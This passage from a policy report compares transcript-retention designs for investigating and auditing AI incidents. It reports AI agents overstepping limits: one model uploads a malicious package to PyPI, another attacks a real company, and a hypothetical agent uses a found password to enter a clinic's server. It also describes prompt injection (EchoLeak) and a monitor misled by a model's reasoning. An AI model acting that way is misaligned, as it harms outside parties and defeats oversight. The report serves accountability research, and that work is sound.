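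The loss would matter most for detecting well-organised attackers, who are the most likely to spread their work over several accounts. But whichever design it uses, the provider still holds payment details and other account data that can link those accounts.

### Many small archives

Customer-held storage splits one large archive into many smaller ones. As in the earlier example with 1,000 customers, this makes the worst theft much smaller but does not by itself lower the average loss.

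That example left out the monitoring software. If one service has permission to read the storage of 1,000 customers, an intruder who takes over the service may be able to read all of it, even though each customer's text is stored separately. A provider could reduce this risk by running a separate copy of the software for each customer, with its own credentials, and by releasing keys only after attestation. The hospital could also limit how much text the software may decrypt in an hour. An intruder would then take longer to copy the archive and be more likely to set off an alarm.

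EFS and PSP both require the hospital to keep a copy of the text, which a thief could steal, whereas ordinary ZDR doesn't require anyone to store it. CX Today quotes Anthropic as saying that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", which is roughly right only about privacy from Anthropic's employees. The extra risk is small for a customer that already saves all its prompts and answers, but a customer that had deliberately saved nothing now has an archive to protect. Convective advises buyers to include these records in their own access controls and retention policies.

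Courts could also order the disclosure of logs in the new archive. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has said whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs from a customer's servers. American courts can order a party to produce documents it controls, even if another organisation stores them. A plaintiff might argue that permission to decrypt the logs amounts to control, and the provider would reply that the permission covers only automated safety checks. Someone suing the hospital would not need this argument, because the hospital plainly controls its own storage. The hospital would also have to keep any relevant transcripts beyond the 30-day retention period.

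## What investigators and auditors can do under each design

After an incident, investigators have to establish what happened, in what order, why the model acted as it did, whom it affected and whether the records are complete. Auditors often start without an incident and check whether a company's account of its safety work is true. Investigators and auditors need different records, so a log that helps one may not help the other.

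### The records each question needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training data. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as a web page with hidden malicious instructions. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent notices, interprets, decides or acts.

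They also list the records that help identify each cause. The table applies their list to the five questions and adds the outside records that Zhao and Dai and colleagues recommend.

| Question | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Tool calls, their results, error messages and the model's answers |
| In what order? | Timestamps and session identifiers |
| Why did the model do it? | Prompts, everything the agent read, its written reasoning, the exact model version and settings |
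| Whom did it affect? | Tool results, account identifiers and the affected systems' own logs |
| Is the record complete? | Logs from the software around the model, and a second record outside that software |

Investigators need the most text when they are trying to establish why an AI system acted as it did. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data, a flaw known as EchoLeak. From the public accounts, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and followed them anyway. These faults might need different fixes, and investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to tell them apart.

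*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that manipulated text may be present only before or during an attack. If an attacker takes down a malicious web page the next day, the transcript may hold the only copy of its text. Investigators may also need logs from several agents, because one agent can continue another's work, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. They would also allow longer storage in riskier settings, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, with fuller versions available to investigators on request. They acknowledge that zero data retention may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest that strict rules on who qualifies for it could reduce misuse. Those rules would not help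 investigators when an agent malfunctions for an honest customer, such as a hospital.

### How full transcripts changed Anthropic's conclusions

Anthropic changed its explanation of its models' break-ins after studying the transcripts more closely. In July 2026, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation and apparently believed it. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit what it is already doing.

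In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, during a hacking exercise. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Researchers later showed each tool result from the transcript to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions.

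The two figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers asked the separate copies a direct question, whereas the original model did not address it in 27% of its actions. But the original model called the environment simulated in the other 72%, so the gap between the figures is still large.

The researchers also edited the transcript and reran the model from chosen points. In the transcript, just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, they inserted evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays, much as it had without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by its original route.

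The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target:

| Text the researchers added | Replays in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct note to the model that access was prohibited | 0% |

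The model had already identified the company as real in its reasoning, so more proof of this barely changed its behaviour. It had assumed the exercise authorised the attack, and it behaved differently once the text contradicted this assumption.

A summary of the run could not replace the transcript in these tests, because even the position of a sentence affected what the model did. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it.

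Anthropic could have used metadata alone to notify victims. Timestamps and network addresses could have shown that the runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, that they reached the public internet and which systems they contacted. A list of commands would also have shown that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task before and during its break-in. But neither record would have shown that Mythos 5 called the internet a simulation while Opus 4.7 recognised a real company, so engineers would have had little basis for deciding what to correct in each model.

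Even with the full text, the researchers could not determine what the models believed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to a follow-up question, but in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The company published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis.

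A model's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. When one of Anthropic's monitors read Mythos 5's reasoning along with its actions, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning mentioned a simulation and the monitor concluded that the actions were harmless. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Investigators should therefore judge the actions before reading the model's explanation of them.

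OpenAI has described a similar incident, in which a model broke into a real website with the same address as a fictional target. OpenAI wrote, relying partly on an investigation by the evaluation firm Irregular, that the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. This explanation may be right, but Anthropic withdrew a similar one after testing it.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

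While gathering material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed, so the inquiry was useful before it began. Anthropic's agreement with METR provides an initial eight weeks to investigate the incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, and Anthropic allows those employees to share confidential information.

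In October 2026, Anthropic announced broader access for six METR staff, which its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like". 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that this access nearly equals that of the company's own risk-assessment team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive ones. Anthropic argues that some evidence would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should examine it and publish their reasoned conclusions.

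Such redactions can be extensive. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for the work, which supports its independence, but readers still cannot check the redacted evidence.

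METR can at least tell readers how much is missing from its published reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies involved redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews an Anthropic risk report, METR tries to mark each conclusion that draws on unpublished evidence.

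OpenAI has also loosened its terms for evaluators. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

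Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI agreed that the team could publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

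OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR found the programme much more restrictive in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme does not fulfil the promise. A narrow task makes it easier to limit which transcripts an evaluator reads, but also gives the company more influence over what the evaluator can discover.

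Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model could not have caught the recent incidents that arose earlier in development. That is a good argument for giving evaluators transcripts of training runs and internal tests, but it does not require giving them customers' conversations. Employee-like access need not include those conversations, since Anthropic's own staff cannot normally read what customers send to its most capable models.

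### Controls on the people who read transcripts

Companies screen some of the people who handle customer data. An OpenAI security document from November 2024 lists background checks, where legal, and annual security training. Background checks may exclude some dishonest applicants, but they do not limit how much an approved employee can read.

A narrow approval limits what an investigator can read. It can name a case, the transcripts the case covers and an expiry date, and a second person can grant it. Someone investigating the hospital's cloud key would receive one transcript instead of access to 30 million. However, the relevant transcript may fall outside the approval, as the fourth Anthropic incident fell outside the first search. A company can reduce this problem by letting software search widely while people read only the matches.

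Access records are useful only if someone compares them with the approvals. If a case covers 12 transcripts and a reviewer opens 400, software could raise an alarm the same day. The provider could also send each customer the access records for its own transcripts. A hospital, for example, might notice that a reviewer had opened its transcripts when no open case involved the hospital.

For red-team archives and other hazardous text, a company could require two people to view a passage together on a computer that cannot copy or send files. This doubles the staff time, so it makes more sense for a few dangerous transcripts than for a thousand routine flags a day.

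Auditors can often work from a random sample. The imaginary provider holds 730,000 flagged transcripts, and 10% of them contain a hazardous completion. An auditor who read 400 at random would usually get an estimate within three percentage points of that figure. Halving that margin would take 1,600 transcripts. The provider should publish a hash of the complete list before the auditor draws the sample, so that it can't remove awkward cases afterwards without being detected.

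### Four cases under five designs

Four invented cases show what each design leaves an investigator to work with. In the first design, the provider keeps all text for 30 days. In the next three, it deletes the text as soon as its software has processed it, and keeps only offset records, hashes or aggregate totals for a year. In the last, business customers hold the text and decide how long to keep it.

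| Design | Stolen key, discovered on day 45 | Agent in an outside system, discovered on day 10 | Lawsuit, filed on day 120 | Check of a reported flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text for 30 days | Too late | Mostly answered | Too late without an earlier legal hold | Possible by sampling |
| Offset records | Shows a key was present, but not which | Shows types of data, but not actions | Does not show the advice | Counts only |
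| Hashes | Finds the key if a detector caught it | Verifies a surviving copy | Verifies an exact copy | Counts, and fixes the list for sampling |
| Aggregate analytics | No help | No help | Shows general patterns only | Totals, with hints about errors |
| Customer-held logs | Answered if the customer kept the text | Mostly answered if the customer cooperates | Answered if the customer kept the text | Only for customers who agree |

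### The stolen key

On day 0, the hospital's coding agent opens a configuration file and prints the cloud key. On day 45, the hospital finds a stranger using that key and asks the provider whether it leaked through a transcript.

Under the 30-day rule, the provider deleted the text 15 days earlier. It may still have access records showing that a reviewer opened transcript T-4821, but no record that the transcript contained the key. An offset record would show that the transcript contained a cloud key at position 12,040, but not which one, and the hospital may have dozens. With both records, the investigator would have a reviewer to question.

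A keyed hash works best for tracing a stolen credential. The provider can hash the credential and find every transcript in which a detector caught it. If the provider changes its hashing key every month, it must keep the old keys to search older transcripts. A match would show which transcripts contained the credential, but not who took it. Finding no match would not rule out the provider's transcripts as the source, because the scanners tested on real web applications missed at least a fifth of exposed credentials.

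The contents of customer-held logs depend on the product. With Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the hospital's storage would have received the whole exchange. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing stores only what a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects, so it might not have stored a routine repair. Even a stored record would normally expire on day 30.

### The agent in an outside system

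Suppose instead that the hospital's agent finds a password in an old script and uses it to enter another clinic's server. The clinic notices on day 10.

With the full text, an investigator can follow each command, see which patients' records the agent opened and read the reasoning that preceded the break-in. The provider can also replay the run with different instructions, as Anthropic did. The agent's software may have left some actions out of the transcript, so the investigator would compare it with the clinic's own server log.

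Offset records would show that passwords and patient numbers appeared, which might help the clinic estimate how many people to warn. They would not show whether the agent used the password. If the provider had also kept a redacted transcript, the investigator could follow most of the sequence but might not be able to tell which password opened the server.

Hashes help only if a copy of the transcript survives. On day 10 the developer's laptop probably still holds one, and the investigator could check it against the provider's hash. Aggregate analytics would place the run in a large group of ordinary programming tasks, and the group's description would not mention the clinic.

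When customers hold the logs, the hospital has the conversation, but the provider has the model and can test why it acted as it did. The clinic has neither, so it depends on both the hospital and the provider. The hospital's log may also lack the model's raw reasoning, which AI companies do not always give to customers. METR reports that OpenAI gave it access to raw reasoning for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

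### The lawsuit

A patient sues on day 120, saying the hospital's chatbot told them to stop taking a medicine. The court needs the chatbot's exact words and enough of the conversation to show what the patient had asked.

By then, the 30-day store no longer holds the chat. If the patient had complained on day 20 and mentioned legal action, the hospital could have asked the provider to preserve it. An offset record marked "health condition" would show that illness came up, but not what the chatbot advised. Aggregate totals might show that the chatbot often discussed stopping medicines, which could support a claim that the hospital should have known of a problem. They cannot establish what the chatbot told this patient.

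If the patient exported the whole conversation, the provider's hash could verify it. A screenshot of one answer would not match a hash of the whole transcript. Hashing each message separately would let the patient prove that one answer was genuine, but the hospital could object that the surrounding messages changed its meaning.

If the hospital kept its own log, the court can order it to produce the conversation and might publish it, as the Tumbler Ridge ruling shows. But the hospital is the defendant, so the patient has reason to suspect that it edited the log. A hash held by the provider would reveal any changed message. If the hospital deleted the conversation after learning of the claim, the court might penalise it.

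### The reported flag rate

If a lab reports that it flags 0.1% of its transcripts, an auditor can check that figure under any design that records each verdict. A million transcripts should contain 1,000 flags. The lab could alter the verdicts before the audit, but the auditor could detect this if the lab had already published hashes of them.

A correct count is only weak evidence of how well the classifier works. A lab could halve its flag rate by raising the threshold, even if people used its models in the same way as before. Anthropic's monitor produced rates of about 1% and 50% for the same actions, depending on whether it read the model's reasoning. An auditor therefore needs to know what the classifier read, and ideally to rerun it on the same text.

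With full text, the auditor can estimate the share of correct flags by reading a few hundred flagged transcripts. Missed cases are much harder to find, because only about one in 91,000 of the imaginary provider's unflagged transcripts contains a hazardous completion. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor would have to read about 272,000 unflagged transcripts chosen at random. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about 26 years of full-time work. The auditor could instead concentrate on transcripts that scored just below the threshold, but this would miss any hazardous ones that the classifier scored far below it.

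An auditor cannot tell from offset records and hashes whether a flag was correct. Aggregate analytics can point to groups of conversations that the classifier seems to misjudge, as Clio did with résumé advice. But that assessment comes from another model, and nobody can check it because the text has been deleted. With customer-held logs, the auditor needs each customer's permission, and those who agree, say 300 of 1,000, may well be the ones with the least to hide.

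Planted tests avoid much of this difficulty. The auditor writes 200 harmful conversations, sends them through ordinary accounts with the lab's permission and counts how many the classifier flags. If the classifier flags 180, it catches about 90% of such attacks, give or take four percentage points. This works under all five designs and exposes no user's text. But it covers only the kinds of attack the auditor thought to write, and the lab's engineers must not know which accounts the auditor is using.
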